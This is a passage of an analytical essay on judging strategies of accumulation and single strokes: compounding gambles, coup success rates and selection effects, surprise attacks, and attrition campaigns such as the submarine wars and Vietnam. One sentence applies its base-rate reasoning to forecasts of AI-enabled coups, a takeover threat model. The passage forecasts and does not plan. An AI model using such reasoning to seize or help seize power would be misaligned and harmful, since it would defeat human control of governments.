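The calculations for accumulation so far assume that the amount each action adds or subtracts does not depend on the current total, but it often does. A movement with more members can recruit more, and a company with more capital can invest more. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) contrasts winning a dollar on each coin toss, which is additive, with compound interest and the spread of an infectious disease, which are multiplicative.

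The standard example is a fair coin toss that raises a gambler's wealth by 50% on heads and lowers it by 40% on tails. The average result is a gain of 5% a round. But one win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of 10% over two rounds. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, conclude that a gambler who keeps playing will see wealth shrink by about 5% a round in the long run, with a probability that approaches 1.

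Both figures are correct because they measure different things. After 100 rounds, average wealth across a very large number of gamblers is about 130 times the starting amount. The typical gambler, with 50 wins and 50 losses, has about 0.5% of the starting amount left. Only 14% of gamblers are ahead after 100 rounds, and about one in 7,000 is ahead after 1,000 rounds. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) explains that the average keeps growing while the share of gamblers who are ahead shrinks, because a few enormous winners account for nearly all the wealth.

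Logarithms make the typical result easy to calculate, since they turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of final wealth is the sum of the logarithms of the growth factors, so the √n argument applies to it:

average log growth = ½ × ln(1.5) + ½ × ln(0.6) ≈ −0.053 per round

This corresponds to multiplying wealth by about 0.95 each round. For moderate fluctuations there is a useful approximation:

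typical growth ≈ average growth − ½ × variance of growth

In the coin game, average growth is 5% and the standard deviation is 45 points, so half the variance is about 10% and typical growth is about −5%. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, state that fluctuations lower long-run growth when gains compound, even if the average is unchanged, but not when gains are added. A cumulative actor whose gains compound can therefore improve its prospects by making its results steadier, without raising its average.

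If the gambler stakes only a quarter of current wealth each round, the factors become 1.125 and 0.9, and typical wealth grows by about 0.6% a round. The accumulated growth still takes more than 300 rounds to match one standard deviation of luck. Peters and Adamou define the best long-run choice as the one that will eventually be ahead with any chosen degree of certainty, but this definition doesn't specify when.

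People seem to adjust to compounding to some extent. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, participants were more cautious when gambles multiplied their wealth than when gambles added to it, and they came close to the level of caution that maximises growth over time. An assessor should not assume that a capable actor will accept every gamble whose average outcome is favourable.

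The average across gamblers still matters in some cases. If many actors share their gains and losses after every round, each can get close to the 5% average, and Peters and Adamou accept an average as meaningful when such pooling exists. The lucky few also matter to anyone worried that one actor among many will succeed. With twenty independent gamblers, the chance that at least one is ahead after 100 rounds is about 95%, even though the typical gambler is nearly broke.

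The coin game is also simpler than a war or a political struggle. Its odds never change, so the logarithm of wealth has a stable average growth rate that an observer can discover. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) warns that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, where the course of events can depend on its starting point and on what has already happened. Taking logarithms corrects for compounding, but past growth is still not a reliable guide to the future if the opponent changes its behaviour.

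### Early ruin and heavy tails

A good average also doesn't help an actor that is eliminated before its gains accumulate. The actor with a 55% chance of gaining a unit is certain to get 20 units ahead only if it can survive any temporary loss. If falling 5 units behind eliminates it, it has about a 36% chance of being eliminated before it gets 20 ahead. With a reserve of 20 units instead of 5, that chance drops to about 2%, even though the average gain is the same.

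Ruin matters especially when gains compound, because no percentage gain can restore a total of zero. Peters and Gell-Mann therefore treat zero wealth as a special state. An actor with a 1% chance of destruction in every period has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 periods, however much it gains along the way. Surviving every period is itself a conjunctive plan, so the product rule applies even to an actor that never deliberately risks everything.

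A different problem arises when results have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but common enough to dominate the total. One disaster or windfall can then outweigh hundreds of ordinary results, and the spread may shrink far more slowly than the √n argument implies. Sometimes the results have no finite average to approach. The classic example is a gamble that Nicolas Bernoulli proposed in 1713, now called the St Petersburg paradox. The prize doubles each time its probability halves, so every possible prize adds the same amount to the average and the sum grows without limit.

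A record of small, steady gains is weak evidence against a heavy tail, because a campaign can go on for a long time before the rare event occurs. The assessor needs to know both what actions have usually done and the worst that a single one could do. In salami tactics, for example, a misjudged slice might provoke a major war.

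## Using the record of coups and surprise attacks

The odds that a single stroke will succeed are hard to calculate from the conditions it depends on, so an assessor may prefer to look up how often such strokes have worked. Coups are the best documented. About half of all attempts succeed, which is more than one might expect from multiplying the probabilities of ten conditions. The count is sound, but it covers only attempts that plotters chose to make, at moments they chose, which limits what we can infer from it about other plans.

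### What the datasets count

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to remove the sitting chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. By this definition, there were 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

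The rate depends on the details of the definition. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, so their coup counts as a failure. Some earlier researchers listed only coups by the armed forces. Such lists tend to miss failures, because civilians in government often start a coup and leave the army to decide whether it succeeds. One example is the attempt by the Senegalese prime minister Mamadou Dia in 1962, which the army did not back. Powell and Thyne began with fourteen older lists and rejected about 810 of the events on them. In 171 cases they found no evidence that anything had happened. In another 167, nobody had openly challenged the leader, usually because the event was only a plot or a rumour.

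*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares several datasets with its own, which covers only military coups and requires the plotters to hold power for ten days. The table also includes counts by the political scientists Naunihal Singh and Erica De Bruin, and by Monty and Donna Marshall of the Center for Systemic Peace.

| Dataset | Years | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
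|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, updated | 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 | 49% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| De Bruin | 1950–2017 | 409 | 207 | 51% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| Marshall and Marshall | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |

Most of these rates are close together, but the lists share sources, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Albrecht and colleagues started from Powell and Thyne's list, dropped 34 events and added 37.

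The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, also records plots that never became attempts. Its 2026 release lists 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies since 1945. Two success rates follow:

successes ÷ attempts = 472 ÷ 880 ≈ 54%

successes ÷ all known plots = 472 ÷ 1,161 ≈ 41%

Neither rate includes the plots that nobody discovered. If there were another 281 of these and all came to nothing, the success rate for plots would be 33%. If there were 1,000, it would be 22%. The rate for known plots could also be too low, because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. This is one reason Powell and Thyne leave plots out. If half of the 281 conspiracies were inventions, the rate for known plots would be 46%.

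The right denominator depends on what the assessor already knows. An assessor who hears that tanks have surrounded the presidential palace can reasonably start from 54%, but even 41% is probably too high if they have heard only that three colonels have been meeting in secret.

The totals also depend on how thoroughly researchers search and which events they count. The Cline Center added 94 events in its 2025 release, including 66 that Powell and Thyne had discarded, and another 67 in 2026, mostly from the Colpus dataset. Powell and Thyne announced substantial revisions to their own list in August 2026, when they added an attempt in Niger. A difference of a few percentage points between two success rates may therefore reflect only how researchers coded the events.

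Mixing up the categories can produce a false finding. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) used Cline data for 1950–2021 to study how participation affects success. It treated conspiratorial coups as weak attacks, with few participants, and found that all 198 had failed. That result is probably true by definition, since the Cline Center uses "conspiracy" for plots that stopped before an attempt. Coups succeeded in 45% of the country-years with any coup activity, but in 59% once these 198 are removed. The figures for popular coups are more informative. Of these, 71 of 82 succeeded, though people may have joined because the coup already seemed to be winning.

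### Coups as coordination games

Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) tries to explain why some coup attempts succeed and others fail. According to Anderson's *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2016), Singh defines an attempt as explicit action by some part of the military, police or security forces, intended to overthrow the government. To succeed, the attempt must displace the government for at least a week and bring in a substantively different one.

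Singh thinks the main problem facing an officer on the day of a coup is guessing what other officers will do. Most units have not committed themselves when a coup begins, and their commanders want to avoid both a civil war and ending up on the losing side. In Singh's view, the two established accounts of coups miss this problem. Edward Luttwak's handbook treats coups mainly as battles, which the faster and more skilful side tends to win. Others treat them as elections within the armed forces, in which officers back the side they agree with.

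Game theorists call this a coordination game. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that Singh uses the version known as the battle of the sexes, in which two players prefer different outcomes but would both rather agree than split. A small example shows how it works. Suppose that two officers each command a regiment, and one of them dislikes the rebels. This officer values a united army under the government at 3, a united army under the rebels at 2, and a split army at 0. If p is the chance that the other officer joins the rebels, the two choices are worth:

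joining = 2 × p

staying loyal = 3 × (1 − p)

The officer should join if p is above 60%. For an officer who likes the rebels, the values 3 and 2 are swapped, so he should join if p is above 40%. Sympathy changes the threshold, but either officer will join a coup that looks certain to win and oppose one that looks certain to lose. Once enough officers expect the same result, they bring it about by acting on that expectation.

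This explains why plotters want the radio station. A broadcast reaches all the commanders at once, and each of them knows that the others have heard it. In Singh's view, the plotters should use it to announce that the coup has succeeded and that the important units have joined, even if that isn't yet true, rather than to explain their grievances. The same reasoning explains why most coups involve little bloodshed. Officers who conclude that their side is losing usually give up, because they see no point in sacrificing their soldiers.

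Singh's strongest evidence comes from interviews with Ghanaian officers who had been on both sides of coups. Most said that their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported. However, officers who backed the winner may prefer to remember acting out of concern for the troops. Seven of the eight cases in the book also come from Ghana, and the eighth is the Soviet coup of 1991. The Soviet plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance, but Yeltsin's side convinced people that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters lost confidence that their troops would obey and called off the attack on the parliament building.

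### A coup that turned on one detail

On 20 July 1944, German officers tried to kill Hitler with a bomb and take over the state. The bomb exploded in the conference room, but Hitler survived, probably because a heavy table support stood between him and the explosion. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) describes what followed. In the early afternoon, when nobody in Berlin could be sure that Hitler was alive, the conspirators told other officers that the entire army had joined them, which influenced many of them. But the conspirators failed to take the radio stations. After the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, even some of the conspirators' supporters deserted them.

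The sequence fits Singh's theory well because the same officers changed sides within hours as their expectations changed. Orbach also uses it to object that ideology affected every decision that day, since both sides assumed that ordinary soldiers were too devoted to Hitler to follow the conspirators while he lived. The objection is right, but the theory can account for it, because officers who didn't share the soldiers' devotion still had to consider it when guessing what others would do. Hitler's death was necessary for the coup to succeed, but the conspirators might have lost even if the bomb had killed him.

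Orbach's other cases are harder to reconcile with Singh's conclusions. In February 1936, junior officers in Japan occupied much of central Tokyo, and some generals seemed ready to support them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down, and no important officer could keep backing it. Singh had argued that civilians rarely matter unless they can influence officers, and the emperor could influence them as no one else in Japan could. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a national television station and made their broadcast, as Singh would have advised. But one station was no longer enough to control what everyone expected to happen, because President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was still free and spoke to the country over an iPhone. Crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks.

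Capturing the leader might have helped, since Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, finds that coups from 1950 to 2017 were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the incumbent. Part of this relationship may run the other way, because plotters can reach the leader more easily when the coup is already going well. Loyal officers can also stop rebels whose messaging is effective. The Strategy Bridge points to a 1967 attempt in Ghana in which, according to Singh, the rebels' messaging nearly succeeded, but loyal mid-level officers ended the attempt by arresting them.

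### Success by rank

Singh sorts coups by the rank of their leaders: generals at the top, majors to colonels in the middle, and captains, junior officers and enlisted men at the bottom. Coups led from higher ranks are more likely to succeed. Generals can use their authority and contacts to persuade others that the outcome is settled. Colonels command the fighting units but have to work harder to convince others that they will win, and the lowest ranks have the fewest ways to influence others' expectations.

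Albrecht and colleagues measure something similar but separate officers in the political elite, such as defence ministers and members of a ruling junta, from all other officers. They find a large difference between the two groups.

| Leaders of the coup | Attempts, 1950–2017 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Officers in the political elite | 191 | 76% |
| Other officers | 286 | 29% |
| All | 477 | 48% |

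The familiar 50% is therefore an average of two very different rates, and few attempts have odds near it. The average would change if the two groups' shares of attempts changed, even if neither group became better at coups. Officers outside the elite led 36 of the 54 attempts since 2000 (67%), compared with 60% over the whole period. If each group succeeded at its historical rate, that mix would produce an overall success rate of about 45%.

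The classification depends on the plotters' position, not only their rank. Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser led coups in Egypt in both 1952 and 1954, but only the 1954 coup counts as an elite coup, because by then he belonged to the junta. It is useful for an assessor to ask what the plotters can already control or influence on the morning of the attempt, because their titles may be a poor guide to this.

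### Capozza and the selection effect

The gap between ranks fits Singh's theory, but it has another possible explanation. In *When Coups Win*, Capozza (2026) observes that plotters decide when to move. They wait, and act as soon as their prospects justify "the risk of hanging". The success rate then measures the odds at which plotters are willing to act, and is very little help in judging the governments they attack. This is a selection effect, a distortion in a success rate caused by actors choosing when to try.

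A simple version of the calculation shows why. Let success bring the plotters a gain b, and failure a loss k, both compared with doing nothing. Acting is worthwhile when:

p × b > (1 − p) × k

which means when:

p > k ÷ (b + k)

The plotters need a chance of success above 50% if the gain and the loss are equally large, but only above 25% if the gain is three times the loss.

In two hypothetical countries, plotters act only when they have a 50% chance of success. One government is weak, and its opponents get such a chance every two years. The other is strong, and its opponents get one every fifty years. Half of the attempts will succeed in both countries, so an observer could tell which government was stronger from the number of attempts but not from the success rate.

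Capozza argues that this is why the success rate stays near one half while the number of attempts falls sharply. The data roughly support the pattern. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports about a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s, around half of them successful, and four or five a year since 2010. Baker and colleagues also find fewer attempts and a fairly stable success rate. Powell and Thyne found similar success rates in Africa and Asia despite very different numbers of attempts, with 52% of 169 succeeding in Africa and 56% of 59 in Asia. Europe's rate was 33%, but from only twelve attempts.

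But the success rate has changed more than Capozza's summary suggests. In Powell and Thyne's data, it peaked around 1970 and 1980, then declined until the turn of the century. From 2003 to 2010, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded. That last change could easily be luck, since a true rate of 50% would produce at least 12 successes in 18 attempts about 12% of the time. The earlier changes may also be luck, but data this noisy provide little support for a theory that predicts a stable rate.

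The theory can also account for the difference between ranks. If the success rate equals the odds that plotters require, elite officers won't act below 76%, which makes sense if they would lose about three times as much from failure as they would gain from success, since they already have power. Other officers act at 29%, so they would have to value success about 2.4 times as much as they value avoiding failure. A captain who could become president might well value it that highly. Singh would say instead that generals succeed more often because they are better at coordinating the army. Both explanations may be right, and we can't tell them apart from success rates alone. Capozza adds that the actors with the least firepower succeed most often, which would be odd if coups were battles but is what we would expect under either explanation.

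The success rate equals the plotters' threshold only if their prospects improve gradually and they judge their odds correctly, and both assumptions deserve some doubt. If a sudden crisis lifts the odds from 20% to 80%, plotters will attack at 80% even if they would have settled for 50%. Plotters who think they have a 60% chance and really have 30% will pull the success rate down, and the record will then reflect their overconfidence as well as their threshold. Some plotters act early because they expect to be arrested. Doing nothing is also dangerous for them, so they lose little more by trying and failing, and they will accept poor odds.

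Baker and colleagues instead assume that an attempt occurs whenever the average benefit of overthrowing the regime is positive, and that the regime's strength affects only whether the attempt succeeds. This lets them estimate the effects of benefit and strength separately, but it rules out the behaviour that Capozza emphasises. If plotters hold back because the regime is strong, the model will tend to count them as having nothing to gain.

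### What coups can serve as a base rate for

Forecasters use a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases, as a starting point. The selection effect makes the 50% success rate of coups a poor base rate for most other attempts to seize power. Suppose that plotters in some country would have a 10% chance of success in a typical year, but wait for the rare year in which they have a 50% chance. The recorded success rate will be 50%. If the author of a scenario chooses the date of a coup, the right figure is 10%.

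Applying the 50% success rate of coup attempts to another case assumes that the actor can wait for a good moment, knows its own odds about as well as officers know their own army, and stands to gain and lose in similar proportions. Few cases outside coups satisfy all three assumptions, and forecasts of AI-enabled coups need the same check. The 50% rate also does not refute a much lower estimate reached by multiplying the probabilities of the conditions for success. Plotters have usually met several of those conditions by the time they launch a coup, and plots that failed to meet them are not counted as attempts.

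The frequency of successful coups is more robust for some purposes because it already accounts for the decision whether to attempt one. In the data used by Baker and colleagues, successful coups occurred in 376 of 10,764 country-years, or about 3.5%. That is a reasonable first estimate of the danger to an average government in an average year of that period, but it needs adjusting for country and date. Singh found that 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had at least one attempt between 1950 and 2000, compared with 50% in Asia. Attempts are also much rarer now.

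The record also gives some idea of the consequences of failure. In work on personal rule, Timoneda argues that failed coups give dictators an opportunity to concentrate power in their own hands, which threats from outside the regime do not. The next plotters may then face a harder target. So the base rate alone does not give the odds that a second attempt will succeed, even when someone is still free to make one.

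### Surprise attacks on the day and in the war

Plotters who hold the government for a week after a coup are close to achieving their aim, but a country that launches a surprise attack on another can do everything it planned on the first day and still lose the war. An assessor therefore needs to estimate separately whether the opening move will succeed and whether the attacker will achieve its final aim.

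In *Surprise Attack* (1982), the American political scientist Richard Betts examined how likely surprise attacks are to succeed once launched, using cases from the Second World War to the Arab–Israeli wars. Victims usually had some warning, but their leaders doubted it or delayed responding because mobilising would be expensive or might provoke the attack they feared. Surprise therefore succeeds more often than the number of things an attacker must conceal would suggest. The cases are again a selected group, because attackers who see that the defender is ready may cancel, and few cancelled attacks become known.

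A successful surprise attack does not always win the war. Germany surprised the Soviet Union in June 1941, Japan surprised the United States that December, and North Korea surprised the South in 1950. All three attackers made large gains at first, but none won its war. Israel's surprise air strike on Egypt in 1967 succeeded and Israel also won the war, which makes the strike a useful comparison with Pearl Harbor.

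| | Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941 | Israeli air strike, 5 June 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Result on the day | Japan sank or damaged eight American battleships | Israel destroyed about 300 Egyptian aircraft, most of them on the ground |
| Next move | Conquests in South-East Asia and the western Pacific | A ground attack on the Egyptian army in Sinai the same day |
| Time the victim had to recover | More than three years | Less than a week |
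| Result of the war | Japan surrendered in 1945 | Israel won in six days |

The two attacks look about equally successful on the day, but they differed in what the victim still had afterwards and how soon it could use it. The attack on Pearl Harbor missed the American aircraft carriers, which were at sea, and left the fuel tanks, repair yards and submarine base standing. Six of the eight battleships eventually returned to service. More importantly, American shipyards were out of Japan's reach. Japan needed the United States to decide that a long war wasn't worth fighting, and the attack made that decision less likely.

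The air strike left the Egyptian army without air cover in the open desert, exposed to Israeli aircraft while Israeli tanks advanced, so Israel did not need Egypt to lose heart. Israel began the ground advance before Egypt could replace its losses. The strike was still very risky, because Israel sent almost its whole air force and kept only about a dozen fighters at home. Failure could have left its cities nearly undefended. By the test of whether the actor could try again, this was a single-stroke strategy that led into a short sequential campaign.

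Even then, the victory did not settle the conflict. The Soviet Union rearmed Egypt, which fought a war of attrition along the Suez Canal and then joined Syria in a surprise attack in October 1973. Within three weeks Israel had driven the Syrians back and crossed the canal to encircle an Egyptian army, but other Egyptian troops still held ground on the east bank at the ceasefire. Egypt then recovered the whole of Sinai under the peace treaty of 1979, so it eventually achieved one of its main aims despite losing in 1967. Whether the 1967 strike was decisive depends on whether we mean the war, the territory or the wider conflict.

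### Whether one stroke can settle a war

The historian Cathal Nolan argues in *The Allure of Battle* (2017) that attrition has decided most major wars between great powers. Commanders and the public remember brilliant battles, but a power with enough people, industry and will can lose several and keep fighting. In Nolan's account, the belief in quick victory did harm by persuading weaker states that skill and daring could spare them a long war they were likely to lose. Germany and Japan both planned for quick victories, and each ended up in the long war it had tried to avoid.

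Nolan's argument is a useful correction for anyone who judges a plan by its first day. It applies best to great powers, which have the reserves to survive a defeat. Quick victories may also be more common than Nolan suggests, because a war that ends within weeks after one battle is less likely to become a major war and attract historians.

Some single strokes have been decisive. Prussia defeated the main Austrian army at Königgrätz on 3 July 1866, and Austria agreed to an armistice that month. Austria could have raised more troops, but the Prussian minister-president, Otto von Bismarck, asked for no Austrian territory for Prussia, so Austria stood to lose less by making peace than by fighting on. In August 1968, the Soviet Union and its allies occupied Czechoslovakia almost overnight. The Czechoslovak leaders told their army not to resist, and the reforms that had alarmed the Soviet leaders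 were over within about a year. Even so, the Soviet leaders failed to install a new government at once, and the reformist party leader, Alexander Dubček, kept his post until April 1969.

In both cases the loser either could not keep fighting or had little reason to. A successful coup often produces the same result, because it captures the army and ministries that the old government would need to fight back. The attack on Pearl Harbor captured nothing, and it left the United States with both the ability and a reason to keep fighting. After estimating the odds of a successful first day, an assessor should ask what the victim could still do a month later and whether it would prefer to accept the loss.

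The outcomes of these plans don't reliably show whether the plans were good. In "Is Strategy an Illusion?" (2000), Betts considers the objection that nobody can tell in advance which strategic risks are reasonable, and that people mistake luck for judgement in hindsight. Betts concludes that sensible strategy is possible but difficult, and prefers simple plans because less can go wrong with them. Israel's strike succeeded, but it might have had a 90% chance of working or only a 60% chance. Japan's leaders knew they were taking a great risk, but an American oil embargo was running down their reserves and they thought waiting would be worse. A low chance of winning may have been enough for them to act, as it can be for plotters who expect to be arrested.

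## Judging a campaign of attrition before it is over

Pearl Harbor committed Japan to a long war that it could supply only by sea. American submarines spent that war sinking Japanese merchant ships, while German submarines tried to cut off Britain in the same way. Both campaigns were cumulative, and both depended on the net rate, here the tonnage sunk minus the tonnage built to replace it. Someone who looked only at the tonnage sunk by the end of 1942 would have thought the German campaign more likely to succeed, but it failed. The Allies lost about 8.2 million tons of shipping that year, roughly as much as Japan lost in the whole war.

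### American submarines against Japanese shipping

Japan started the war with about 6 million tons of ocean-going ships and relied on them for oil, ore and part of its food. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *The War Against Japanese Transportation 1941-1945* (1947) dates the fleet's decline from April 1942, when the Allies still had few submarines on patrol. Japan had captured 823,000 tons of ships in its conquests, but its shipyards never came close to replacing its losses. *The Effects of the World War II Submarine Campaigns* (Pearsall, 1994) gives the figures below, with shipping in thousands of gross tons.

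| Year | Japanese ships lost | Japanese ships built | Net change | US submarines built | US submarines lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 953 | 260 | −693 | 35 | 6 |
| 1943 | 1,803 | 769 | −1,034 | 66 | 15 |
| 1944 | 3,834 | 1,699 | −2,135 | 68 | 19 |
| 1945 (ships to June) | 1,608 | 503 | −1,105 | 39 | 8 |

Submarines caused nearly 60% of these losses, and aircraft and mines caused most of the rest. Submarines alone sank about 50% more shipping than Japan built.

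For much of the first two years of the Pacific War, American submarines had defective torpedoes. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, tests showed that the torpedoes ran 11 feet too deep on average, but the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance blamed the captains' aim. After nine of the 23 torpedoes fired on one patrol failed to hit, the captain of the USS *Drum* reported that the crew had accomplished only half of what it had earned. Submarines sank about 44,000 tons a month up to October 1942, 99,000 a month over the next year, and 215,000 a month from then until August 1944. By then the Navy had better torpedoes, more submarines and bolder captains, and its codebreakers could locate convoys for them. Someone who judged the attrition strategy by its first year would have blamed the strategy for the failure of the torpedoes.

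The campaign survived this bad start because Japan was poorly prepared for a campaign of this kind. Until March 1944, the Japanese navy had only about 25 ships regularly assigned to escorting convoys. It had more than 150 by the end of the year. But by then ships had to take long detours along the coast, and a voyage between Japan and Singapore that once took less than ten days could take 24.

### German U-boats against Allied shipping

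Germany entered the war with 57 U-boats, of which only 26 could operate in the Atlantic. Their commander, Karl Dönitz, wanted 300, so that 90 could always be at sea. In the first year, never more than seven or eight were at sea at once. The next table again gives shipping in thousands of gross tons. U-boat losses are rounded because published counts differ slightly.

| Year | Allied ships lost | Ships built in the US | Net change | U-boats lost |
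|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 (from September) | 810 | 101 | −709 | 9 |
| 1940 | 4,407 | 439 | −3,968 | 25 |
| 1941 | 4,398 | 815 | −3,583 | 35 |
| 1942 | 8,245 | 5,339 | −2,906 | 85 |
| 1943 | 3,611 | 12,384 | +8,773 | 240 |
| 1944 | 1,422 | 11,639 | +10,217 | 250 |
| 1945 (ships to April) | 458 | 3,551 | +3,093 | 120–150 |

Pearsall labels the shipping losses American, but they must cover all the Allies. The Otago Daily Times' *American Shipping* (1945) reports that the head of the US Maritime Commission put American losses at only 6.59 million tons. Pearsall's table also omits ships built in Britain, so the early declines were somewhat smaller than its figures imply. Still, the Allies lost shipping faster than they replaced it until the end of 1942.

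German planners knew that the U-boats had to sink ships at least as fast as the Allies built them. In early 1942, the head of the navy, Admiral Erich Raeder, estimated that the Allies would build 7 million tons that year, which meant sinking about 600,000 tons a month to break even. Allied losses from all causes averaged nearly 690,000 tons a month in 1942, which was above that target, but the target was out of date within a year. American yards alone built 12.4 million tons in 1943, which raised the break-even rate to more than a million tons a month. The time needed to build a Liberty ship, a mass-produced type of freighter, fell from about 250 days for the first ones to about 42 days by late 1943.

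Meanwhile, convoys and aircraft made U-boat operations much more dangerous. Germany lost about 40 U-boats in May 1943 alone, and Dönitz withdrew the rest from the main North Atlantic convoy routes. Pearsall considers American shipbuilding the overriding factor in Germany's defeat at sea, but either the rise in construction or the fall in losses seems to have been enough on its own to reverse the net rate. American shipyards built 4.1 million tons more in 1943 than the Allies had lost in 1942, and even their 1942 output was 1.7 million tons more than the Allies lost in 1943.

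The two campaigns also differed in the ratio of shipping losses to submarine losses. The Allies lost about 97,000 tons of shipping for every U-boat lost in 1942, about 15,000 in 1943 and less than 6,000 in 1944. In each year of the war, Japan lost at least 120,000 tons for every American submarine lost. These ratios include ships lost to other causes, but the difference is far too large for that to explain.

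### When a failure is bad news

Both navies had to decide whether to continue long before they knew the result. In *Cumulative Dynamics and Strategic Assessment*, a dissertation on American military decisions, Friedman (2013) argues that it is often wrong to lose faith in a strategy the longer it goes without succeeding. He says that doing so treats war as a repeated process when it is really a cumulative one.

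A slot machine is a repeated process. The chance of winning is the same on every play, and the player learns what it is by playing. Suppose that an opponent is equally likely to be fragile, with a 10% chance of collapse in each round of fighting, or tough, with a 1% chance. A fragile opponent would survive 20 rounds only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and a tough one would survive them 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). If the opponent is still fighting after 20 rounds, then:

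chance that it is tough = 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.12) ≈ 87%

The expected number of further rounds has risen from 55 to 88. Every failure has been bad news.

In a cumulative process, the opponent gives way once the total damage exceeds what it can absorb. Friedman divides such a campaign into a buy-in phase, in which there is little or no chance of success, and an impact phase, in which success becomes possible. An attacker who expected no success during the buy-in phase learns nothing from its absence. For example, if the opponent will break at either round 30 or round 100, the attacker gets no evidence about which during the first 29 rounds and finds out in round 30.

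Repeated failure can even reduce the number of rounds an attacker expects to have left. Suppose the attacker starts with a flat prior, considering every breaking point from 1 to 100 rounds equally likely, so it expects to fight for about 50 rounds. After 40 rounds without success, only the breaking points from 41 to 100 remain, with an average of about 70. The attacker now expects a longer war in total, but it has already fought 40 rounds, so it expects only about 30 more. It could therefore be right to continue, even if it might never have started a war that it expected to last 70 rounds.

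The table compares several priors. In the last row, the chance that the opponent lasts more than x rounds is (50 ÷ (50 + x))², which gives an average of 50 rounds but allows for some extremely durable opponents.

| What the attacker believes at the start | Expected rounds remaining at the start | After 20 failures | After 40 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any breaking point from 1 to 100 is equally likely | 50 | 40 | 30 |
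| The opponent breaks at round 30 or round 100 | 65 | 45 | 60 |
| The chance is exactly 2% in every round | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The chance is either 10% or 1% in every round | 55 | 88 | 98 |
| A few opponents can last almost indefinitely | 50 | 70 | 90 |

A simple formula accounts for all five rows:

new expected remaining cost = (old expected remaining cost − 1) ÷ (1 − chance of success in this round)

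After a failed round, the attacker subtracts that round from the number it expected to need, then adjusts the result upwards because the opponent survived. The adjustment is larger when the round had seemed more likely to succeed. The expected number of rounds remaining therefore rises whenever the round's chance of success, multiplied by the old expected number, is greater than 1. With the flat prior, the first round gives 1% × 50, or about 0.5, so the expected number falls. With the 10% or 1% opponent, it gives 5.5% × 55, or about 3, so the expected number rises.

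Friedman shows that the expected remaining cost always falls if the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve). It stays constant if the prior is exponential, as in the 2% row, and can rise if the prior has a heavier tail than an exponential. It can also rise suddenly if there is a gap between possible breaking points, as in the second row. The formula applies to slot machines as well as wars, so the contrast between repeated and cumulative processes matters less than it first appears. The assessment depends on how likely success seemed in the rounds that failed, and two assessors who disagree about that can draw opposite conclusions from the same record.

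The historical evidence on which prior to use is mixed. In Friedman's data on wars between states since 1816, the expected remaining duration falls almost continuously as a war goes on. Civil wars and other conflicts show no such clear pattern. About a quarter of insurgencies collapsed before suffering 5,000 casualties, but only about a tenth collapsed between 5,000 and 10,000. This suggests that insurgents who survive the early losses tend to be tougher than average, although some of the others stopped fighting for different reasons.

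### Vietnam and the body count

The United States fought the Vietnam War largely as a cumulative campaign. Its commander, General William Westmoreland, hoped to reach a "crossover point", after which the Communist forces would lose fighters faster than they could replace them. The army measured progress by counting enemies killed or captured, a figure known as the body count.

The body count in Vietnam, like a count of dead Islamic State fighters, covered only losses. Replacements depended on reserves, recruitment, desertion and training time, and American officials knew little about any of these. Ambassador Maxwell Taylor called the enemy's ability to rebuild its units "one of the mysteries of this guerilla war".

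Errors in the count could also reverse the apparent net rate. Suppose the army reports 10,000 enemy losses a month and estimates 9,000 replacements, so the enemy seems to be shrinking by 1,000 a month. If the true losses are 8,000, the enemy is growing by 1,000 a month. An error of a fifth of the reported losses is enough to make a failing campaign look successful, and the total of enemy dead rises in either case.

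Reaching the crossover point would not have shown when the war would end, either. The opponent begins to shrink at the crossover point but does not give in until the critical point. Japan's merchant fleet began to shrink in April 1942, and Japan surrendered 40 months later.

American officials had the same trouble judging the bombing of North Vietnam. In 1966, the Jasons, a group of senior scientists who advised the Defense Department, reported that they could find "no firm basis" for saying whether any feasible level of American effort would be enough. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that there was presumably a point at which slightly more pressure would make the enemy negotiate, but that nobody was likely to recognise it in advance. Friedman's theory shows that this argument can be sound, because a lack of visible results doesn't prove that an unknown critical point is far away.

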